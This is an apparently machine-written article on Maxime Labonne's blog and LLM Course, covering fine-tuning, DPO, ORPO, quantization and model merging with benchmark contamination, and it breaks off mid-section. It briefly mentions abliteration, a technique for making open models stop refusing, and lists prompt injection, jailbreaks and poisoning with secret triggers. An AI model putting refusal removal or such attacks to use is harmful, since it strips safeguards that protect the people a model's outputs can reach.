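# Maxime Labonne's blog and LLM Course on fine-tuning open models

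## Maxime Labonne, his blog and the LLM Course

Maxime Labonne is a machine-learning researcher and the head of post-training at Liquid AI, a company that builds small language models for phones, cars and laptops. Outside work, he writes a technical blog and runs the LLM Course, a free collection of study guides, articles and programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. LLM is short for large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. His tutorials show readers with ordinary hardware how to download such a model, train it further for their own tasks, shrink it to fit on a home computer, or combine it with other models. One post, from June 2024, is about making a model stop refusing requests, which bears on an open dispute over whether safeguards can last in a model that anyone can download.

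### From network security to language models

Labonne studied computer security before he turned to machine learning. His list of publications includes his 2020 doctoral thesis at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, *Anomaly-based network intrusion detection using machine learning*. Anomaly-based detection builds a statistical model of normal network traffic and raises an alarm at whatever departs from it. He did his thesis research at the French atomic energy commission. According to Stackforce's professional profile, *Maxime Labonne*, he started a research job at Airbus in February 2020 and joined the bank JPMorgan Chase in November 2022.

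Labonne came to language models through his security work. In a podcast interview, Masters of Automation's *Maxime Labonne*, he recalled noticing near the end of his doctorate that network protocols are a form of communication, so a transformer, the design behind most language models, could learn them as it learns English. He trained a transformer on network protocols at Airbus. At JPMorgan he worked on language models and wrote a 2023 paper with Sean Moran on detecting spam email from only a few labelled examples. He also told the interviewer about a project to generate software tests automatically. He and his colleagues had worked hard to fine-tune their own model for it, but ChatGPT then came out and outperformed everything they had compared.

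According to Stackforce, Labonne joined Liquid AI in March 2024. No other source confirms the month, but AI Engineer's *Foundation models and on-device AI*, a conference organiser's page, lists him under Liquid AI for its June 2024 World's Fair. He was therefore very probably on the company's staff when he published the post on refusals. His job there does not make the post a company position, since the blog and the course are personal projects and Liquid AI publishes models and articles under its own name. He also notes on his profile that his opinions are not his employer's. He was still at the company in October 2026, when he co-signed Monigatti's *Build specialized multimodal models with LFM3* (2026), a staff article about its newest models.

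### Weights, open weights and the stages of training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the text a user types in. Training adjusts the weights. Nearly everything that distinguishes one model's behavior from another's comes from the weights. This includes the facts it can recall, how politely it answers, and which requests it turns down, none of which anyone wrote in as separate rules.

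Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, whereas a company that sells access to a model over the internet usually keeps the weights on its own servers. LFM3, which Labonne's employer, Liquid AI, released in October 2026, is a current example of an open-weight model. According to the company's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), the text model fits in about one gigabyte of memory when compressed, and a user can fine-tune any model in the family on a single graphics processor. Developers who release a model's weights do not always publish the data and code used to produce them. In the LLM Course, Labonne recommends OLMo 2 partly because its developer, the research institute AI2, published both.

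Labonne told Masters of Automation that he sees two end points for the field. In one, a very capable system runs in a data center, and its customers never learn what is behind the interface. In the other, people run models on their own devices and know exactly what they are running. He works toward the second because of privacy, cost and ownership, though he regards the two as complementary.

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. *New Course! Enroll in Pretraining LLMs*, an announcement from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, calls the result a base model and says it needs further fine-tuning for performance and safety. A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

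All training after that point is called post-training. On the podcast Chain of Thought, Labonne defined it as turning a model that does autocompletion into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model on questions like those real users will ask, each paired with a good answer. In the LLM Course, Labonne writes that this step teaches a model how to structure answers and brings back part of the knowledge it learned in pre-training, but that any new knowledge stays superficial and developers shouldn't expect to teach a model a whole new language this way.

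Preference alignment comes next. Each training example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected answer to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the first more likely and answers like the second less likely. In a conference talk, *Everything I Learned Training Frontier Small Models*, Labonne (2026) gave figures that show why this step is useful. One of Liquid AI's small reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, repeated the same words endlessly in about 15 percent of its benchmark answers before post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses only good examples, barely changed the rate. For the preference stage, the team generated six answers to each prompt and had a panel of other models score them. The best became the preferred answer and the worst, often a looping one, became the rejected answer. The rate fell sharply, and a final stage of reinforcement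 learning, which rewards answers that a program can check, brought it close to zero.

Developers usually train in refusals at this stage too, by preferring an answer that declines a harmful request over one that complies. *How do LLMs actually work?*, a free programming course from freeCodeCamp, also places the shaping of "helpful and safe" behavior after supervised fine-tuning. The division is loose, since supervised fine-tuning examples can contain refusals as well. Labonne told Chain of Thought about a team at a Tokyo hackathon that fine-tuned a Liquid AI model to act as a bicycle. Asked to explain the transformer architecture, it replied that it did not know, because it was a bike. The team trained in that refusal as a joke, but safety refusals are also stored in a model's weights, which the user of an open-weight model controls.

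### A blog that starts with the code

Labonne described his method on the blog's introductory page while he was still at Airbus. He wanted to start with practice and implementation before explaining an algorithm and, where possible, to retrace through experiments how its inventors had arrived at it. He argued that people discover an algorithm's hidden assumptions only when they have to build it themselves.

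He has since given a more personal reason, telling Chain of Thought that open-source work is "quite selfish" for him because he writes to learn, and knowing that strangers will read the code makes him check it. Several of his tools began as by-products of articles. For example, he wrote a program to automate model merging so that he could compare methods for a tutorial, and academic researchers later used it in their own experiments.

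The tutorials appear on his own site, on Hugging Face (the main public library of open-weight models) and in the online magazine Towards Data Science. Most come with a notebook, a document that combines explanation with code the reader can run. Readers can often run it on Google Colab, a service that gives them access to Google's computers through a web browser. They can check his procedures by rerunning the code, but this does less to confirm his judgments about quality, which often rest on a single training run and a few benchmarks.

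### What the course contains

Labonne created the course's GitHub repository on 17 June 2023. *The Large Language Model Course* (Labonne, 2025) presents the course as two main roadmaps, one for "LLM Scientists", who build models, and one for "LLM Engineers", who build applications on top of them. An optional third track, LLM Fundamentals, covers the mathematics, Python, neural networks and language processing that the other two assume.

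The Scientist track has eight topics. The first is how a transformer turns text into numbers and back. The next six are pre-training, preparing datasets for post-training, supervised fine-tuning, preference alignment, evaluation, and quantization (storing weights with fewer bits). The last, "New Trends", covers what did not fit elsewhere, including model merging. The Engineer track also has eight topics: running models, storing documents in searchable form, feeding retrieved documents to a model (two topics, basic and advanced), agents that use tools, faster text generation, deployment, and security.

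Each topic gets a short introduction, a few paragraphs of definitions and advice, and a reading list. The lists make up most of the course. Labonne selects videos, papers, documentation and blog posts, including his own. He told Masters of Automation that this curation was much of the point, because a newcomer should get an overview of the field before specialising. There are no lectures, graded exercises or certificates, but he set up a chatbot that answers questions about the material and quizzes the learner.

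The course covers evaluating models with automated benchmarks, human graders and other models. Labonne says benchmarks suit concrete tasks but suffer from contamination, which happens when test questions leak into training data. Human graders are less reliable on factual accuracy, and models that act as judges favor their own outputs. He also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

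The course uses "alignment" in a narrower sense than most writing on AI safety does, to mean the training stage described above. Labonne says developers designed this stage to adjust tone and reduce toxic or invented content, and now increasingly use it to improve performance. The course doesn't cover whether a capable system might pursue its own goals.

The last topic in the Engineer track is security. Labonne lists prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input that hijack its answer), leaks of confidential prompts or data, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety features), and the poisoning of training data to plant secret triggers. He advises developers to attack their own applications before release and monitor them afterwards. These measures protect a developer from hostile users or data, but they have little bearing on a user who owns the weights and wants to alter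 them. The course covers that case under "New Trends," in the entry on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. There it presents abliteration, the technique from the June 2024 post, as a research result to try out and a way to change a model's behavior without training.

### Notebooks and a handbook

The repository groups its notebooks under tools, fine-tuning, quantization and other subjects. The tools are the best known. Labonne built them so that a user fills in a model's name and a few settings and then presses run:

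- LLM AutoEval runs benchmarks on a model.
- LazyMergekit merges models.
- LazyAxolotl starts a fine-tuning job on rented hardware.
- AutoQuant produces compressed versions of a model in several formats.
- ZeroSpace sets up a web page for chatting with a model.

With such notebooks, modifying a model takes only about as much skill as filling in a form. That is their purpose, and it matters for the later dispute over safeguards.

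Labonne and Paul Iusztin wrote the *LLM Engineer's Handbook*, which follows a single application from design to deployment. In the course, Labonne advertises the book as a way to support his work and promises that the course will stay free. According to AI Engineer's *Maxime Labonne*, he also wrote an earlier book on graph neural networks, which process data about connections such as those between computers.

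### How many people use it, and how current it is

GitHub users can star a repository, much like bookmarking it. RepositoryStats' *mlabonne / llm-course* (2024) counted 40,179 stars on 21 December 2024. SourcePulse's *llm-course* listed 78,099 in April 2026, and Trendshift's *mlabonne/llm-course* listed about 85,300 on 27 November 2026. That is a lot for teaching material, but not the record. Raschka's *LLMs From Scratch Reaches 100,000 GitHub Stars* announced that milestone for a comparable free repository.

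The course's GitHub stars measure attention better than they measure study. In Trendshift's daily figures for autumn 2026, the course gained about 20 stars on an ordinary day. On 18 October it reached tenth place on GitHub's own list of trending projects, a ranking that Star History's *mlabonne/llm-course* also records, and over three days it gained 772 stars, more than a third of its two-month total. A Chinese-language post on 18 October advised people to bookmark the course first, whether or not they ever studied it. Nobody publishes figures on how many readers finish a track or can fine-tune a model afterwards. The nearest thing to evidence is a January 2025 Hugging Face post in which Labonne, writing as mlabonne, said many people had told him the course helped their careers.

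That post announced a "2025 edition" with a rewritten Scientist track and promised work on the Engineer track. He evidently did some of it, since the Engineer track now covers agent tools and speed-up methods from later in 2025. The last commit (a saved change) that beam's *Is mlabonne/llm-course still actively maintained?* (2026) found in the spring of 2026 was from 5 February. The site automatically rated the project "dying", which is too harsh for a reading list because the formula counts things a course does not have, such as package downloads. Trendshift found no merged contributions from outsiders between late September and late November, but this is also weak evidence of neglect, because the repository had merged only one in its first eighteen months, against 80 commits in all. Still, Star History recorded no activity in the week to 21 November, and Labonne admitted to Chain of Thought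 that he tends not to maintain his open-source projects very well.

The course's mathematics, basic account of transformers and order of the first training stages all hold up, but its examples are older. Labonne still suggests GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as a frontier system for generating training data, and he illustrates the scale of pre-training with the 15 trillion tokens used for Meta's Llama 3.1. By 2026 his own team was using 28 trillion for a model with only 350 million weights. The course also treats reinforcement learning as one family of methods within preference alignment, whereas his 2026 talk makes it a separate stage with its own tasks and data. The talk is a better guide to how Labonne trains models now.

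## Tutorials on fine-tuning and quantization

Labonne's fullest worked example of fine-tuning is *Fine-tune Llama 3.1 Ultra-Efficiently with Unsloth*, a beginner's guide he published on Hugging Face in July 2024, days after Meta released Llama 3.1. He advises readers to first try cheaper methods, either putting a few solved examples in the prompt or using retrieval, which means looking up relevant documents and giving them to the model along with the question. In his experience, these often solve the problem. Fine-tuning is worth considering when they fall short on quality, cost or speed and the reader has examples to train on.

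When a model doesn't know a field, Labonne recommends further pre-training on raw text before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on wholly new material tends to make a model invent more answers. He says 100 to 1,000 preference pairs can be enough for a small change to an existing assistant, such as making it name a different company as its maker.

### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Labonne writes that it often gives the best results but needs several high-end graphics processors (GPUs) for a model with 8 billion weights, partly because the computer must keep a record of recent changes to each weight. It is also the method most likely to destroy what the model learned before, which can include refusing certain requests.

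LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and learns a correction to them. A transformer keeps most of its weights in large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA replaces such a matrix W with

W + sBA

where B and A are two thin new matrices and s is a fixed number that sets the strength of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. LoRA then trains 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent as many. The product BA is as large as W, but it can only combine 16 patterns, so LoRA works well when a new task calls for a fairly simple change to the model. A higher rank allows a richer correction and uses more memory. B normally starts out as all zeros, which means that training begins from the original model's behavior.

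Users set s through a parameter called alpha. In standard LoRA, s is alpha divided by the rank. Labonne set both to 16, which would make s 1, but he used a variant that divides by the square root of the rank, so s was 4. The variant keeps the correction from becoming too weak at high ranks.

QLoRA uses less memory than LoRA because it stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. Labonne says it reduces memory use by up to 33 percent compared with LoRA but takes about 39 percent longer to train. He chose it for the tutorial so the job would fit on a single GPU in Google Colab.

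### The Llama 3.1 run

The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B was a 5.4 GB download, compared with 16 GB for the original. Labonne added LoRA matrices to every linear layer, which gave him 42 million parameters to train, or 0.52 percent of the total. He trained on FineTome, 100,000 conversations that he selected from a larger public collection using a program designed to recognise educational web pages. He admits that the program is only a rough guide to the quality of instructions and answers, though he still calls the dataset "ultra-high quality".

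One pass through the data took 4 hours and 45 minutes on an A100, a data-center GPU. Labonne estimates 19 hours and 40 minutes on the cheaper L4, and 47 hours on the T4, which Google offers for free. He suggests that readers with slow hardware train on 10,000 samples, which would take the T4 a little under five hours at the same rate.

He then tested the model with one prompt, asking whether 9.11 is larger than 9.9. It correctly answered "9.9", but a random guess between the two numbers would be right half the time. Labonne says this was a quick check for obvious problems, not a rigorous evaluation. He did not ask the model the same question before training, or ask the assistant version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had released alongside it. The tutorial is good evidence that a beginner can complete such a run for little or no money, but it doesn't show whether the result is any better than Meta's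 free assistant.

### DPO: learning from pairs of answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the older method of preference alignment. Developers first train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to earn high scores from that model. Labonne (2024) wrote in *Fine-tune Mistral-7b with Direct Preference Optimization* that in his experience the method was unstable, hard to reproduce and expensive.

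Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the scoring model. It uses two copies of the chatbot: one that trains, and a frozen reference copy. Labonne explains the method in words. In symbols, adapted from the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), Liquid AI's paper on its LFM2 models, the loss for one preference pair (the number that training tries to reduce) is

L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

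Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the reference copy's probability for the same answer. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, and log is the natural logarithm. β controls how far the model can drift from the reference copy. With a larger β, a smaller shift is enough to make the loss low. Labonne set β to 0.1, a typical value.

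Before training, the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The logarithms are now 0.693 and −0.693, and their difference is 1.386. Multiplying by β gives 0.139, and σ(0.139) is 0.535, so the loss has fallen only to 0.626. To reduce it to 0.05, the difference must reach about 30. Because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, this requires a change of only roughly 15 percent in each token's probability if both answers are 100 tokens long.

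Labonne applied DPO to OpenHermes-2.5, a version of Mistral 7B that had only undergone supervised fine-tuning. He used a public dataset whose preferred answers came from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and whose rejected answers came from Llama 2 13B, a weaker model, so nobody had to rank answers by hand. After trying several settings, he trained for 200 steps with LoRA, which took about an hour on an A100.

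The new model averaged 6.7 points higher than the original on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models on public benchmarks. Labonne called the gain unexpectedly large, and much of it came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In *NeuralHermes 2.5*, written under the name mlabonne, he reported that the model beat the original on most but not all benchmarks.

The training curves are a reason to be cautious about what the model learned. The loss fell almost to zero within 50 steps, and the model soon ranked every pair correctly. Labonne suggested that the difference between preferred and rejected answers may have been too obvious. In the one pair he printed, the rejected answer opens with "Sure!" and the preferred answer goes straight to the point. A model can learn to avoid such openings without learning much about which answer is better.

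### ORPO: two stages in one

In April 2024 Labonne published a tutorial on odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which combines supervised fine-tuning and preference alignment in a single run. ORPO addresses a side effect of supervised fine-tuning. According to *Fine-tuning with ORPO and Unsloth*, training on good answers also makes undesired answers more probable, because the data doesn't mark any answer as worse than another.

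ORPO adds a second term to the loss to counter this. A Korean-language guide, *TRL*, gives the total as L = L_SFT + λ · L_OR. The first term is the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answer. The second shrinks as the odds of the preferred answer rise above those of the rejected one, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). λ sets the second term's weight. ORPO uses no reference copy, so it needs less memory than DPO, and it also needs one fewer training run.

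Labonne tried it on Llama 3 8B, using about 40,000 preference pairs that he had assembled from public datasets. As mlabonne, in *OrpoLlama-3-8B*, he reported averages over four groups of benchmarks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Meta's base model | 45.42 |
| ORPO on 1,000 pairs | 46.76 |
| ORPO on the full dataset | 48.63 |
| Meta's own assistant version | 51.34 |

A single hobbyist run closed a little over half of the gap between Meta's base model and its assistant. About two thirds of the improvement came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Labonne did not train the same base model with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, so these scores can't show whether one training stage is better than two.

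### Quantization

Rounding weights also makes a finished model small enough to run at home. Labonne covered this in a series of posts in 2023, beginning with absmax (absolute maximum). To store weights in 8 bits, absmax divides each by the largest absolute value in the group, multiplies by 127 and rounds to a whole number. Reversing the scaling recovers the approximate weights. *A Visual Guide to Quantization* classes absmax as symmetric because a weight of zero stays exactly zero.

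Take the weights 0.5, −1.2 and 3.0. The largest is 3.0, so the multiplier is 127/3, or about 42.3. If the same group also contains a weight of 30, the multiplier drops to about 4.2:

| Weight | Stored, largest weight 3.0 | Recovered | Stored, largest weight 30 | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 0.496 | 2 | 0.472 |
| −1.2 | −51 | −1.205 | −5 | −1.181 |
| 3.0 | 127 | 3.000 | 13 | 3.071 |

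The outlier raises the error on 0.5 from under 1 percent to more than 5 percent, because most of the whole numbers cover the empty range between 3 and 30. With 4 bits, if the stored values run from −7 to 7, both 0.5 and −1.2 round to zero.

GGUF, a file format for the program llama.cpp, limits the damage from outliers by quantizing weights in small blocks. *Quantize Llama models with GGUF and llama.cpp* (Labonne, 2023) explains the method from the program's source code. In the basic 4-bit version, Q4_0, each block has 32 weights and its own multiplier, so an outlier can reduce the precision of only the 31 other weights in its block. The multiplier takes 16 bits, which raises the average to 4.5 bits per weight. Other versions use extra bits for the parts of the model where rounding does the most harm. Q4_K_M, one such version, cut Labonne's 7-billion-weight model from 13.5 GB to 4.08 GB, and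 the slightly larger Q5_K_M cut it to 4.78 GB.

Labonne recommended Q5_K_M and advised against 2-bit and 3-bit versions, which he said drastically reduced performance. He again tested the model with a single prompt, asking for a short Python function, but he also cited another developer's comparison of how well the compressed models predicted text, in which GGUF did only slightly better than the alternatives. GGUF's practical advantage was that llama.cpp can run a model on a CPU and move as many layers to the GPU as will fit.

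GPTQ, the subject of another 2023 tutorial, reduces the error differently. Hugging Face's *Understanding Post-Training Quantization with LLM Compressor* explains that it rounds a layer's weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error so far. Suppose two weights are both 0.4, only whole numbers are available, and the inputs they multiply always rise and fall together. Simple rounding turns both into 0, so their combined effect falls from 0.8 to 0. GPTQ would round the first to 0, raise the second to 0.8 to compensate, and then round that to 1, giving a total much closer to 0.8. It needs sample text to run through the model to determine which weights can compensate for each other.

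GPTQ has lasted better than most of what Labonne taught in 2023. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (ICLR 2026) calls it a standard method and proves that, when it processes a layer from last to first, it is identical to a classical algorithm for finding a nearby point in a lattice, or regular grid. In September 2026, Red Hat's *Understanding W8A8 INT8 LLM quantization* used GPTQ with a second technique to shrink Llama 3.1 8B, the model from Labonne's tutorial, from 14.96 GB to 8.0 GB.

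### From the tutorials to Liquid AI's models

The models in these tutorials are well out of date, and so are many of the settings. Liquid AI's publications since 2025 show how Labonne's post-training team has changed its methods, including how it builds preference data. In the January 2024 tutorial, other models had written both answers in every pair. For LFM2, the team paired the best and worst of several candidates, the method Labonne described in his 2026 talk. The team started from about a million conversations, compared the existing answers with five new ones from the model, and favored the model's own answers when scores tied. After filtering, it had about 700,000 pairs, many of which contrasted better and worse answers from the model itself.

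The team also changed the DPO loss, dividing each logarithm by the number of tokens in the answer so that long answers would not count for more. The *LFM2 Technical Report* gives scores only for the finished models, so the effect of these changes is unknown. The company measured the scores with its own software. The 1.2-billion-weight model scored 74.89 percent on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, against 73.98 percent for Alibaba's larger Qwen3-1.7B. On the mathematics test MATH 500, it scored 42.4 percent against Qwen's 70.

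The evidence is much better for endless repetition, the problem from the same talk, because Liquid AI measured it after each stage. In *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, published in January 2026, preference alignment cut the rate of repetition from 14.98 to 4.32 percent. For this model, the team had added a rule that if any of the six candidate answers looped, a looping answer became the rejected one, regardless of its score.

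Reinforcement learning then reduced the rate to 0.36 percent. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program checks which are correct. Suppose two out of eight are right, and each earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25, so training makes the two correct answers more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the other six less likely, with a weight of 0.25. An answer that loops never reaches a result, so it can't earn the reward. Early in training, the team also subtracted points for repeated phrases. The team discarded groups in which the answers were all right or all wrong, because they gave training nothing to compare. When this training stalls, Labonne advises going back a stage and adding similar problems to the supervised examples.

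The finished model scored 88 percent on MATH 500, against 63 percent for Liquid AI's ordinary assistant of the same size. The two differ in more than reinforcement learning, since the new model also writes out its reasoning before it answers. It did slightly worse than the assistant on IFBench, a test of following instructions, and Liquid AI still recommends the assistant for chat and creative writing. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* reports that the new model matched Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning mode on an index of overall quality compiled by the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

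By July 2026 Liquid AI had a more precise method for reducing loops, which Sam Paech described, with contributions from Labonne and others, in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*. DPO compares whole answers, but this method finds the single token at which a loop begins, often an ordinary word such as "the", "So" or "Wait". It then trains the model to prefer up to 20 plausible alternatives at that point, while keeping its other predictions nearly unchanged. On hard mathematics and coding prompts, the looping rate of an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B fell from 10.2 to 1.4 percent. For Qwen3.5-4B, another company's model, the rate fell from 22.9 to 1 percent. Too much of this training created new loops, so the team stopped early. The team used LoRA, as Labonne had in his tutorials, but at ranks of 128 to 256 instead of 16.

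Q4_0, the 4-bit format from his 2023 post, is also still in use. In August 2026, Liquid AI's *LFM2.5 Q4_0* introduced new Q4_0 versions of four small models. Q4_0 was the fastest 4-bit format on the company's test devices but also the least accurate. To recover some of the lost accuracy, the company used quantization-aware distillation, which trains a 4-bit model to imitate the 16-bit original. This training can adjust the weights to values that still work after rounding, whereas the 2023 methods only round a model that has finished training.

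Distillation recovered between 48 and 73 percent of the quality lost to ordinary rounding, and all four models ended up with about 97 percent of their 16-bit scores. These figures imply that ordinary rounding had lowered the 350-million-weight model's score by about 13 percent and the 2.6-billion-weight model's by about 7 percent. For the two smallest models, the new Q4_0 files matched Q5_K_M, the larger format that Labonne had recommended in 2023. Distillation requires an extra round of training that the 2023 tutorial did not need.

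## Tutorials on merging models

Model merging combines the weights of two or more trained models into a new model without further training. According to Interconnects' *model merging*, users of the image generator Stable Diffusion were already merging versions of it in 2022 to get the styles they wanted. On 9 January 2024, Labonne posted a tutorial on Hugging Face about merging language models. It uses MergeKit, a free library by Charles Goddard, who also reviewed the tutorial. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues later reported in *Arcee's MergeKit* that the library had helped people merge thousands of models.

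Merging was appealing largely because it took little computing power or time. In *LLM 模型融合实践指南*, the Chinese translation of the tutorial, Labonne says that a merge needs no GPU and takes about ten minutes. In *Mearge LLMs with mergekit*, another blogger's rerun of the tutorial on Google Colab, the merging step took under four and a half minutes. Labonne also wrote that merging had produced many of the best models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but this claim is harder to check.

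### Why weights can be combined

Averaging two models trained separately from scratch normally produces a model that doesn't work. Suppose one network has a unit that responds to French and a second that responds to computer code, while another network has the same two units in the opposite order. Both networks work, but in their average, each of the two units responds weakly to both French and code. Models fine-tuned from the same base largely avoid this problem, because their units start out identical and fine-tuning usually changes them only a little. All the models Labonne merged in the tutorial descend from Mistral 7B.

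Two models with the same base can still mix badly. *Model Merging*, a newsletter survey, describes the usual check, which measures the error along a straight line between the two models' weights. If the error stays level, any mixture of the two should work about as well as either model.

### Four methods

SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, treats each matrix of weights as one long vector and moves from the first model's vector to the second's along an arc instead of a straight line. For vectors a and b separated by an angle θ, the result is

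SLERP(a, b; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] · a + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] · b

where t runs from 0 (all a) to 1 (all b). Take a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), which are 90 degrees apart. At t = 0.5 both multipliers are 0.71, so the midpoint is (0.71, 0.71), which still has length 1. A plain average gives (0.5, 0.5), whose length is only 0.71. Labonne preferred SLERP partly because it avoids this shrinkage. The advantage is much smaller for closely related models, since at an angle of 10 degrees a plain average loses only 0.4 percent of its length. When the vectors are almost parallel, MergeKit uses the plain average anyway.

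SLERP merges only two models at a time, though users can merge the result with another model. Labonne also varied t across the network's layers. In his example, the attention layers, which move information between tokens, use the first model's weights at the start of the network and shift to the second's by the end. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, do the reverse. He calls this a classic configuration but doesn't test it against an even mixture.

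TIES can merge several models at once. It works on the changes that fine-tuning made to the base model's weights. It first trims each model's changes, keeping only the largest (half of them in Labonne's example). For each weight, it then adds up the positive and negative changes separately and compares the size of the two totals. Finally, it averages the changes that have the sign of the larger total and ignores the rest. Suppose three models changed one weight by +0.4, −0.1 and +0.2, and all three changes survived trimming. The positive total of 0.6 is larger than the negative total of 0.1, so the merged change is the average of 0.4 and 0.2, or 0.3. A plain average of all three would be about 0.17, because it would include the −0.1.

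DARE discards changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it drops 90 percent, it multiplies the remaining changes by ten. For example, if fine-tuning raised 1,000 weights by 0.01 each, DARE would leave about 100 of them raised by 0.1, and the total change would still be about 10. With so few changes left, two models rarely alter the same weight. Labonne dropped only 47 percent, fewer than DARE's inventors recommended, because this seemed to give better results. He combined DARE with the vote on direction from TIES to merge three models into Daredevil-7B, which he called the best merge in the tutorial.

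*Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), which introduced DARE, reported modest benefits from it. In one comparison, adding DARE to five existing merging methods changed their average results by −0.03 to +0.84 percent.

Passthrough stacks layers from different models to make a deeper one, without mixing their weights. Labonne took all 32 layers of one Mistral model and put the last 8 layers of another on top, which gave him 40 layers and 8.99 billion weights. This can work because each layer adds a correction to a running representation of the text, and related models use similar representations. However, the added layers were never trained on input that had already passed through all of another model's layers. Labonne called the method very experimental. His main example of success was Goliath-120B, which someone else had built from two 70-billion-weight Llama 2 models.

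### Marcoro14 and Beyonder

In the tutorial, Labonne used SLERP to create Marcoro14-7B-slerp from Marcoroni-7B-v3 and Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1, which was already a merge. In early January 2024, the new model ranked highest among models with 7 billion weights on the Open LLM Leaderboard, averaging 73.01 over six benchmarks. According to the model card *Marcoro14-7B-slerp*, the only model listed above it had 9 billion weights.

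Labonne then ran a second set of benchmarks and compared the merge with OpenHermes-2.5, the starting model in his DPO tutorial:

| Benchmark group | Marcoro14 | OpenHermes-2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 44.66 | 43.07 | +1.59 |
| GPT4All | 76.24 | 73.12 | +3.12 |
| TruthfulQA | 64.15 | 53.04 | +11.11 |
| BigBench | 45.64 | 40.96 | +4.68 |
| Average | 57.67 | 52.57 | +5.10 |

More than half of the lead came from TruthfulQA. OpenHermes was not one of the two models he merged, so the table can't show whether the merged model outperformed either of them.

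In March 2024 Labonne published a second tutorial, *Create Mixtures of Experts with MergeKit*, on combining models while keeping parts of them separate. In a mixture of experts, each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Developers normally train the experts and the router together. MergeKit instead copies the experts from finished models and takes the remaining weights from one of those models.

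Labonne's example, Beyonder-4x7B-v3, has four experts, taken from models for chat, code, mathematics and role-play. To set up the router, he gave MergeKit a few typical words for each expert, such as "python" and "algorithm" for code. MergeKit runs the words through the model and averages their internal representations. When the finished model processes a new token, the router compares the token's representation with these averages and chooses the two closest experts. The router therefore needs no training, although how well it chooses depends on the words.

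Beyonder combines four 7-billion-weight models but has only 24.2 billion weights, because the experts share everything outside the feed-forward networks. All the weights must be in memory, even though only two experts process each token. Labonne reported that Beyonder was the best model of its type on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, and came close to Mixtral, a much larger mixture of experts that its developer had trained as a single model. He also tested it on private questions, which can't have leaked into training data, and found it less sensitive to changes in wording than its own chat expert, but he gave no figures. He warned that such models are slower and need more memory than ordinary merges, and may be no better if they have only two experts.

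### Contaminated parents

Because the leaderboard's benchmarks were public, models could easily be contaminated by training on them, deliberately or accidentally. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers. Merging can pass this advantage on, because the memorized answers are in the weights. Contamination also spreads quickly when people choose models to merge by their scores, since that favors the contaminated ones.

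The Hugging Face thread *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* records how users traced one leak to two popular preference datasets, both of which contained prompts from TruthfulQA. Leaderboard staff tested the models users had named, confirmed contamination and began to flag them, but said testing every model would take too much computing power. One user complained that people were by then merging merges of merges, some with eight or more ancestors.

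Labonne had warned about this in the tutorial. He considered it safe to assume that Marcoro14 was contaminated, and advised anyone who wanted a good model rather than a high rank to merge only models that were not themselves merges. The model card includes Marcoro14's rank but not the warning.

Other people built on Marcoro14 anyway. *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape* is another thread on the leaderboard's forum, about the spread of suspected contamination from Marcoroni-7B-v3 into many later models. One participant traced it through Marcoro14 and a fine-tuned version of Marcoro14 to Labonne's next merge, Beagle14-7B. The evidence against Marcoroni was circumstantial, based on its ancestry and suspiciously high scores, and staff never flagged it before its makers deleted it. Labonne said that he was embarrassed to have spread contaminated models and that all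 of them should be flagged, including his. He had started again from cleaner ones, but he thought the current merges still seemed better than uncontaminated models. He also thought TruthfulQA and GSM8K, the school mathematics test, were bad benchmarks that people shouldn't use, though two months later he chose Beyonder's mathematics expert partly for its GSM8K score.

The deletion also prevents readers from repeating the tutorial's main example, as the Japanese reading notes *Merge Large Language Models with MergeKit* point out.

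### AutoMerger and the end of the leaderboard

Labonne also automated the process with AutoMerger, a program that picked two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20 and merged them. It used SLERP with a probability of 40 percent and DARE with TIES otherwise, keeping the settings for each method fixed.

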